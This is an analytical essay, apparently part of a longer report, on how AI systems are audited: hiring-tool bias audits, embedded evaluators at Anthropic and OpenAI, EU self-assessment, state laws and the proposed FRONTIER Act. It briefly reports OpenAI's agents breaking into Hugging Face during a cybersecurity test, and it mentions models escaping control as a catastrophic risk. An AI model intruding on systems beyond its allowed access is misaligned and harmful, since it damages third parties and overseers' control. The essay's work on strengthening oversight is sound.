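In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144. Under the law, an employer that relies on an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have a bias audit less than a year old, post a summary online and notify candidates. The auditor must not have helped build or sell the tool, and must not have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer or the vendor still normally chooses and pays the auditor.

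The law prescribes the calculation, which removes one choice that companies could otherwise exploit. The auditor compares selection rates as the 80% rule does, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. But the law sets no minimum score. An employer whose tool scored 64%, as the CV tool did, could post that figure and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

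For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if a tool replaces human judgement or weighs heavily in the decision. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt, has no such tool or is ignoring the law. An employer whose audit would look bad also has a reason to decide that it is exempt.

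New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible had received only two complaints in about two years. It found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work well because applicants often don't know that a tool has assessed them.

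The city made audits compulsory and standardized the calculation, but unlike the Gujarat trial, it did not assign auditors, pay them centrally or routinely recheck their work. Its disappointing results are therefore not evidence that those reforms would fail.

### PAI's proposals for outside assurance

PAI addressed the market for outside checks in a series of reports published from February 2026. It supports internal checks too, but thinks outsiders can add impartiality, as well as skills that a company may lack. It wants governments to create rules that give outsiders the access they need, and to bring experts together to work out which risks each kind of assessor handles best.

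For the assessors themselves, Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends something like the system for doctors or lawyers:

- a shared description of the skills an assessor needs, with regular tests of competence
- professional bodies that vet their members and publish a list of them
- procedures for complaints and whistleblowers
- published disciplinary decisions, including expulsion
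- insurance to cover an assessor's mistakes, once insurers offer it

These measures could remove incompetent assessors and give some protection to honest ones, who could tell a demanding client that bending the rules would end their own careers. But Gujarat already had qualifications, certification and the threat of expulsion, and its auditors still filed false reports on a large scale. PAI's key recommendations don't change who chooses or pays the assessor.

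Some of PAI's other ideas come closer to what worked there. It suggests that assessors' contracts with a professional body could let that body see client information for oversight, and recommends peer review. A body with those powers could pick audits at random and repeat part of the work, as the engineering colleges did. PAI also asks funders to support independent assessors, especially nonprofits, which would make assessors less dependent on clients' fees.

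Companies rarely ask for outside checks. Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* reports that 52% of participants at a Glasgow workshop PAI helped run named low demand as one of the biggest gaps. Assessors told PAI that clients were least likely to request monitoring after release, when some faults first appear. PAI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* predicts that demand will come from regulation, liability or the market, and says assessors often can't get the systems and documents they need.

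*What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* (Wahl, 2026) summarises PAI's explanations for the low demand for outside assessment. Many companies don't understand the risks or don't know that outside assessors exist. Some are waiting for clearer regulation, and others fear for their trade secrets or think their own testing teams are good enough. These explanations are plausible, but they leave out the most important incentive here, which is that a company has good reason not to pay for an assessment it suspects its product would fail.

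When Pratt and colleagues asked workshop participants which policies looked most promising, 46% of the 76 who answered chose legislation and 41% chose public registers of AI uses and reports of incidents. The respondents were attending a conference on AI standards, and many may work in the industry, so their answers are weak evidence of wider opinion. Fewer chose legal protection for companies whose systems have passed an assessment. PAI has doubts about a general exemption from lawsuits, because it could shift the cost of accidents to the public while testing methods are still immature.

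Insurance could eventually create demand for outside audits without a new law. If an insurer charged less to cover a system that had passed one, the customer would save money, and the insurer would have a reason to prefer strict auditors because it would pay for problems they missed. That would be a better incentive than a client's wish for a clean report. But PAI acknowledges that insurers can't yet price these risks well and would mainly cover legal liability. A harm that nobody can successfully sue over would still cost the company little. Wahl is enthusiastic about the idea but works for Armilla, which sells AI insurance.

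Other researchers have focused more on the institutions around an audit. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three colleagues compared audits in finance, health and environmental regulation, and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make companies accountable. The results depend on how the system handles things like auditors' access, their accreditation and what happens after a bad finding. *AI Auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024), which Raji co-wrote, examined audits by regulators, journalists, academics, law firms and others, and found that only some led to accountability. The repairs that followed Gender Shades show that outsiders without formal power can succeed, but those researchers had a product they could test and a fault the press could easily explain.

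The law matters even for voluntary audits. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) noted that regulations such as Local Law 144 had created some of the demand for AI assurance, and that the US federal government had begun reviewing rules that might hold back American competitiveness. If the rules are removed, auditors may lose some of their business.

### Who wrote PAI's proposals?

The fourth report in the series, Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, covers how to test AI systems. Resaro notes that car buyers can look up independent crash ratings, while AI buyers often have only the seller's demonstration and a benchmark score. Benchmarks use fixed data, so a tool that transcribes medical conversations may do well on clean studio recordings but badly with background noise or an unfamiliar accent. Custom tests are more informative but cost more, and small organisations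 may not be able to afford them.

Resaro proposes a framework for defining what a good system is in a particular setting and turning that definition into measurable tests. It illustrates the framework with three case studies it carried out itself. Resaro, which joined PAI in October 2025, sells AI testing, so it would benefit if buyers followed its advice. That doesn't make its analysis wrong, and the complaint about benchmarks is common. But its argument for more testing warrants the same scrutiny as a developer's argument against it.

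A working group also guided the series. The Partnership on AI lists 21 members:

| Background | Members |
|---|---|
| Companies that build or use AI: Microsoft, Intuit, Adobe, Mastercard | 6 |
| Firms that sell AI testing or governance services: Eticas, Credo AI, Resaro, Asenion | 5 |
| UK government, including its AI Security Institute | 2 |
| A law firm, A&O Shearman | 1 |
| Others, including Mozilla, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology | 7 |

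More than half of the members therefore came from companies that undergo audits or sell related services. Developers gain if governments accept internal checks, while testing firms gain if governments require external ones, so each group may have restrained the other. Both have less to gain from a public body that assigns auditors and sets their fees, because developers could no longer choose their auditor and testing firms could no longer compete on price. There is no evidence that the group rejected such a proposal, but its membership is a reason to ask why the key recommendations don't include one.

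### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The developers of the most advanced models have recently gone further than PAI's general proposals by letting outsiders work inside their companies. Until then, evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it, and safety depends partly on the company's procedures, which a test of the model can't reveal.

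Apollo's main example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The problem arose well before the final version of the model, so a test of that version could not have caught it. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do the embedded work, but the argument is still good, and it applies to the CV tool too. Someone who tests only the final version won't learn that the company tried four fairness metrics and discarded three.

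Anthropic and OpenAI both announced embedded evaluators in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) covers METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes the company's agreements.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Six employees of METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
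| Who chose them | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What they can see | Much of what an employee can, through internal tools | What each evaluator's agreed scope covers |
| Who publishes the findings | METR | The evaluators |
| What the company can do first | Require redactions | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. If so, METR is not a hired auditor, but it is not fully independent either, because Anthropic chose it. METR would lose no fee by criticising Anthropic, but it could lose its access, which matters because METR exists to study these models. Anthropic also supplies the METR team's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes'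 *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Auditors' right to publish has improved. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI let it read the model's unedited reasoning and test a version called "railfree". But METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. Although METR disclosed this condition, OpenAI could in principle have blocked an unfavourable evaluation, which makes it hard to call the evaluation independent.

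METR's first major report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much the newer terms help. It assessed how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators wrote that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, describe much of what was removed, and report whether its findings depended on the missing evidence.

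Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but a company that wanted to protect its commercial lead would say the same. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't judge whether METR interpreted it well without seeing it. Trusting METR is better than having to trust Anthropic, but outsiders still can't repeat the work.

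SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that hiring an outside auditor does not remove the conflict. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges says an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. A bank can't remove the supervisors whom governments place inside it, though Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to them.

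Gyges is right about authority, and the comparison with banks is overstated, but the arrangement may still be useful. If Anthropic withdrew METR's access, METR could report it publicly, and Anthropic would have to explain why. Six people can also learn a great deal from internal records that no outsider had seen. The concern about social ties is harder to dismiss, because working beside Anthropic's staff every day will probably strengthen them. The reformers in Gujarat distanced auditors from the plants, whereas embedding brings evaluators closer to the company in exchange for better evidence.

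Some of Gujarat's other safeguards would still be possible. Someone other than Anthropic could choose the evaluators and decide when they leave. A second team with the same access could repeat a sample of METR's work, including the parts the public can't see. The four organisations OpenAI uses might be able to check some of one another's work, but only where their agreed scopes overlap. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

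The evaluators also help write the standards for their own work. Staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce co-wrote a long paper on auditing advanced AI (Brundage et al., 2026). These organizations know the practical problems better than almost anyone, but they benefit if companies or governments decide that such audits are necessary.

These arrangements are mainly about safety. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to test the company's claims about critical safety capabilities and safeguards. SecureBio, another of Anthropic's evaluators, specialises in biological risks. If the CV company built its tool on one of these models, an employer might learn from an embedded evaluator's report whether the model could help someone make a weapon, but the report probably wouldn't show whether the tool was less likely to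 shortlist a 45-year-old woman than an equally qualified man.

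## What do laws and public agreements now require beyond self-assessment?

Few laws require anyone outside an AI company to check its systems, and those that do mostly let the company choose and pay the auditor. The EU lets the makers of hiring software certify their own products. California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage risks. Illinois will also require these developers to hire outside auditors, but only from 2028. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, six technology companies promised outside audits but face no penalty if they break the promise.

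| | EU AI Act (hiring tools) | White House accord | California and New York | Illinois, from 2028 | FRONTIER Act (largest developers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Voluntary pledge | Law | Law | Bill in Congress |
| Who sets the criteria? | EU law and technical standards | The company | The company, on subjects the law lists | The company, on subjects the law lists | Congress sets a general test, and the verifier proposes the methods |
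| Who chooses the assessor? | Nobody, since the company assesses itself | The company | Nobody, since the law requires no assessor | The company | The company, from a list of licensed verifiers |
| Who pays? | The company | The company | No assessor to pay | The company | The company |
| Who gets access? | The company's staff, and regulators on request | Not defined | Regulators receive incident reports | The auditor | The verifier, and the government on request |
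| Who publishes? | The company registers the tool but can keep the assessment private | No duty to publish | The company publishes its safety framework | The company, under rules in the law | The company, with redactions that officials can review |
| Who punishes? | National regulators | Nobody | The state's attorney general | The state's attorney general | The US attorney general and some state ones |

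Illinois calls its audits "third-party", but the developer picks and pays the auditor, so they are hired audits.

### Discrimination and catastrophe

The newest audit duties address catastrophic risks rather than discrimination. The laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on the most severe harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps to make a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

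If the CV tool wrongly rejected 100,000 qualified women, the harm would involve no deaths or property damage and would come from many separate decisions. An auditor applying this definition would therefore have no reason to look for it.

Rules on discrimination tend to be weaker. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools but lets employers keep using a tool that scores badly. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in May 2026. According to DCI Consulting's *Connecticut's New AI Law* (2026), employers must tell applicants when an automated tool is involved and give them written notice before a decision, with deadlines in October 2026 and October 2027. DCI also advises employers to run bias audits, but the duty it describes is to give notice, which doesn't show applicants whether the tool treats women and men equally.

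Colorado went further in 2024 with a law requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI and to assess their systems' effects. The state has since weakened that law, as the law firm Wiley reports in *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law*. Ordinary discrimination law still covers employers in all these places, but a rejected applicant needs evidence to bring a case, and an audit would be a good source of it.

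### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes CV-screening tools as high-risk, so their makers have to meet requirements on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the maker checks its own compliance through a procedure called internal control:

1. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
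2. It examines the technical documentation to decide whether the tool does too.
3. It checks that the way it designed the tool, and its plan for monitoring the tool after release, match that documentation.

The company then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark found on toys and electrical goods, and enters the tool in an EU database. No outsider takes part in the process. IBM's researchers borrowed the idea of a supplier's declaration for their FactSheets, but the EU declaration has legal force.

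Some systems need an outside assessor, which the EU calls a notified body. A company that makes a biometric system needs one if it hasn't fully applied the EU's recognised standards. AI inside a product such as a medical device is assessed under the rules for that product, which often involve a notified body too. But the company usually chooses the notified body and pays its fees.

Self-assessment under EU law is still much stricter than under PAI's guidelines. Regulators can demand the documentation and, in some cases, the source code. A large company that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

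The Act requires companies to check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. It also lets them use sensitive data, such as race, for these checks under strict conditions, which removes one of the excuses practitioners gave PAI's researchers. The Act does not specify which fairness metric to use or what score is acceptable. Unless technical standards narrow the choice, the CV company could test for equalized odds, ignore selection rates and declare that its tool complies.

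The argument for self-assessment is mostly practical. Many companies sell high-risk systems, few outsiders are qualified to assess them, and waiting for an assessor would delay harmless products as well as harmful ones. But under self-assessment a regulator will often learn of a fault only after someone complains, and New York City's experience suggests that few applicants do.

The Act originally applied these duties to hiring tools from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Hiring tools would not need an outside assessor under either timetable.

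### The White House accord

The accord is a one-page pledge about frontier models. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Two of these companies, Anthropic and xAI, were not on PAI's 2025 membership list. Amazon, Apple, IBM and Microsoft, all early funders of PAI, did not sign.

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company promises "four layers of controls and audits":

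1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that checks the same thing from outside.
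4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above.

This resembles the three lines model, with an outsider added. The board committee may be the most useful part, since it could let auditors raise concerns without going through the chief executive.

Omissions weaken the accord. Auditors report to the board committee, and the companies do not promise to publish anything. Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. In *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), The News International found no stated consequences for a company that ignores it.

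Trump called the accord "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that he planned to name someone to oversee it and suggested a committee of about ten people. By early November, the administration still had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

The signatories and their supporters disagree about how much the accord settles. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). According to the accord, it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time.

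Avani Desai makes the most specific criticism in *Schellman CEO* (2026), which is that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls, agree on a narrow scope and receive a favourable report. It would have kept its promise, as would a developer that commissioned a thorough investigation.

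Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably win business if companies had to use accredited assessors. Her criticism is still right, as anyone can confirm by checking the text. Her commercial interest shows more in the remedies she proposes. Minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent reviews of assessors' work would all help, but she does not propose that someone other than the developer choose and pay the assessor, which would change how firms like hers find clients.

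### California, New York and Illinois

California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Advocates wanted both laws to require outside audits, but that requirement was dropped from the final versions. California does require developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

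Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in early July 2026, adds what Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls independent verification. Most of the act takes effect at the start of 2027 and the audit requirement a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must then hire an independent outside auditor to check their compliance every year. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises further rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results.

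This means a developer can't skip the audit, as it could under the voluntary schemes. But the developer still influences the result, because it chooses the auditor and writes the framework it must follow. Suppose the framework requires one test for biological risks before each release, and the test is too easy. A compliance audit can confirm that the company ran the test without showing that the model is safe.

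The penalties are also small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can bring a case. A developer that refused an audit would probably lose more from bad publicity than from the fine.

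The state may learn more from the law's reporting duties than from the audits, at least at first. According to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), a developer must report a critical safety incident to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency within 72 hours, or within 24 if people are in imminent danger. It must also send regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, which outsiders otherwise seldom hear about. But the company supplies the facts in these reports too.

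### Licensed verifiers

Another approach is to have government-licensed private organisations do the checking. The state sets the outcome it wants, and these independent verification organisations compete to certify that developers achieve it. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to the scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets". Dean Ball has argued for a similar system, and the nonprofit Fathom turned his version into model legislation.

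Connecticut is trying this on a small scale. Under its 2026 law, the state's consumer protection department can approve up to five verifiers for a pilot, and a policy institute must evaluate how well the pilot works (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). A verifier's certificate would give a company some help in court but not complete protection from liability. The pilot covers compliance with the state's laws on AI and data privacy, so it could in principle include hiring tools. A similar proposal in California, SB 813, would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed in 2026.

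The FRONTIER Act would apply the idea nationally, with different duties for two sizes of developer:

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Who checks | An outside auditor, who needs no licence | The same, plus a licensed verifier |
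| Main question | Did the company follow its own framework? | Does the framework reduce the risks enough? |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |

The verifier's question is better because it can expose a weak framework that would pass a compliance audit. But the bill's test of "enough" is vague. It requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest verifiers could weigh the benefits of faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic and reach opposite answers.

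The bill has several protections that the accord lacks. The compliance auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Verifiers get unredacted records and access to staff. They send their reports to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer can't revise a finished report before officials see it. If officials think a developer has redacted too much from the public version, the Commerce Department can review the redactions. A developer that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $1 million for each day of the violation.

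The bill would also let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings. None of the other instruments comes as close to the repeat measurements in Gujarat. However, the bill does not require that a different verifier do the extra assessment, or that such checks be routine.

The developer would still choose its verifier. The ban on tying the fee to the result covers only the compliance audit, and the bill leaves the rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest to the Commerce Department. Unless those rules prevent it, a developer could pay a verifier less for an unfavourable report or replace it the following year. Each verifier also proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies for a licence. If the department approves several verifiers, a developer can look for the one whose tests its models are most likely to pass, much as the CV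 company can look for a convenient fairness metric.

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, which Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced on 23 July. In September it was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it. According to BillTrack50, it would override state laws on AI auditing and risk disclosure, so if Congress passed it before 2028, Illinois might never carry out its own audits.

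### Remedies for the choice of auditor

Licensing keeps out incompetent assessors and gives the rest a reason to do good work. Fathom, its main advocate, argues that competition lets verifiers improve their methods and that the government can revoke a verifier's licence when its work fails. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the warning.

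Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could work for years before anyone noticed. A department with only two or three licensed verifiers might also hesitate to expel one. Verifiers compete for developers' business, which rewards leniency as well as skill. The bill further weakens the threat of losing a licence by protecting verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless the victim proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, though, few organisations might accept the work, since one claim could bankrupt them.

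A public body could instead assign an auditor to each developer at random, as in the Gujarat trial. But if only one organisation is qualified to test whether a model could help make a biological weapon, random assignment would make no difference. Developers would also have to show their secrets to people they did not choose, and they would lobby the body over which auditors are on its list.

Pooled payment stops a developer from controlling its auditor's fee. If five developers each pay $2 million a year into a fund that pays all their auditors, the total cost is the same as if each had hired its own, but a developer that dislikes a report can't cut the auditor's income. The FRONTIER Act includes a small version of this, in which large developers would pay fees to cover the cost of a federal register. If developers can still choose their auditors, though, the auditors still want repeat business,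 so pooling works best when someone else assigns the auditors. Whoever runs the fund can also set fees too low for thorough work.

AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance to voluntary insurance. Insurers would have the same reason to want strict assessors under either, but if insurance is compulsory, a developer could not avoid the assessment by going without a policy.

Every policy has a limit, so insurers have little reason to require safeguards against losses far above it. Suppose better safeguards would halve the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. They would prevent an average of $50 million of harm a year. But if the policy pays out at most $1 billion, they would save the insurer only $500,000 a year, so it would not insist on safeguards that cost more than that. A higher limit would help, up to the amount that insurers can pay. Insurance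 works better for smaller, more frequent losses, such as discrimination claims against the CV company, but it would compensate only applicants who manage to bring a claim.

### Can government evaluators be independent?

If companies can't be trusted to choose their auditors, the government could test AI itself, as it does with cars. US officials crash cars into walls and publish the results. The nearest equivalent for AI is a small centre in the Commerce Department called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

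CAISSI doesn't depend on developers for its income, but it has little money and unstable leadership. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Over three years, a developer that meets the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for very large companies has spent over 300 times as much on AI as CAISSI would receive. CAISSI's director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in.

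Some also doubt that CAISSI is independent of politicians. In October the administration was planning to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Supporters of the change think being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and money.

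CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders would have no way to notice a change while the reports stay private.

A law could make such a body harder to control by giving its director a fixed term, requiring it to publish its results and funding it through fees. Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce would instead license the verifiers, and only the secretary could suspend a dangerous model in an emergency. An administration that opposed regulation could license lenient verifiers and never use the emergency power. The bill requires a yearly report from the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress rather than the president. The office would examine whether verifiers are independent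 of the AI industry, but the bill doesn't require it to examine whether the Commerce Department is.
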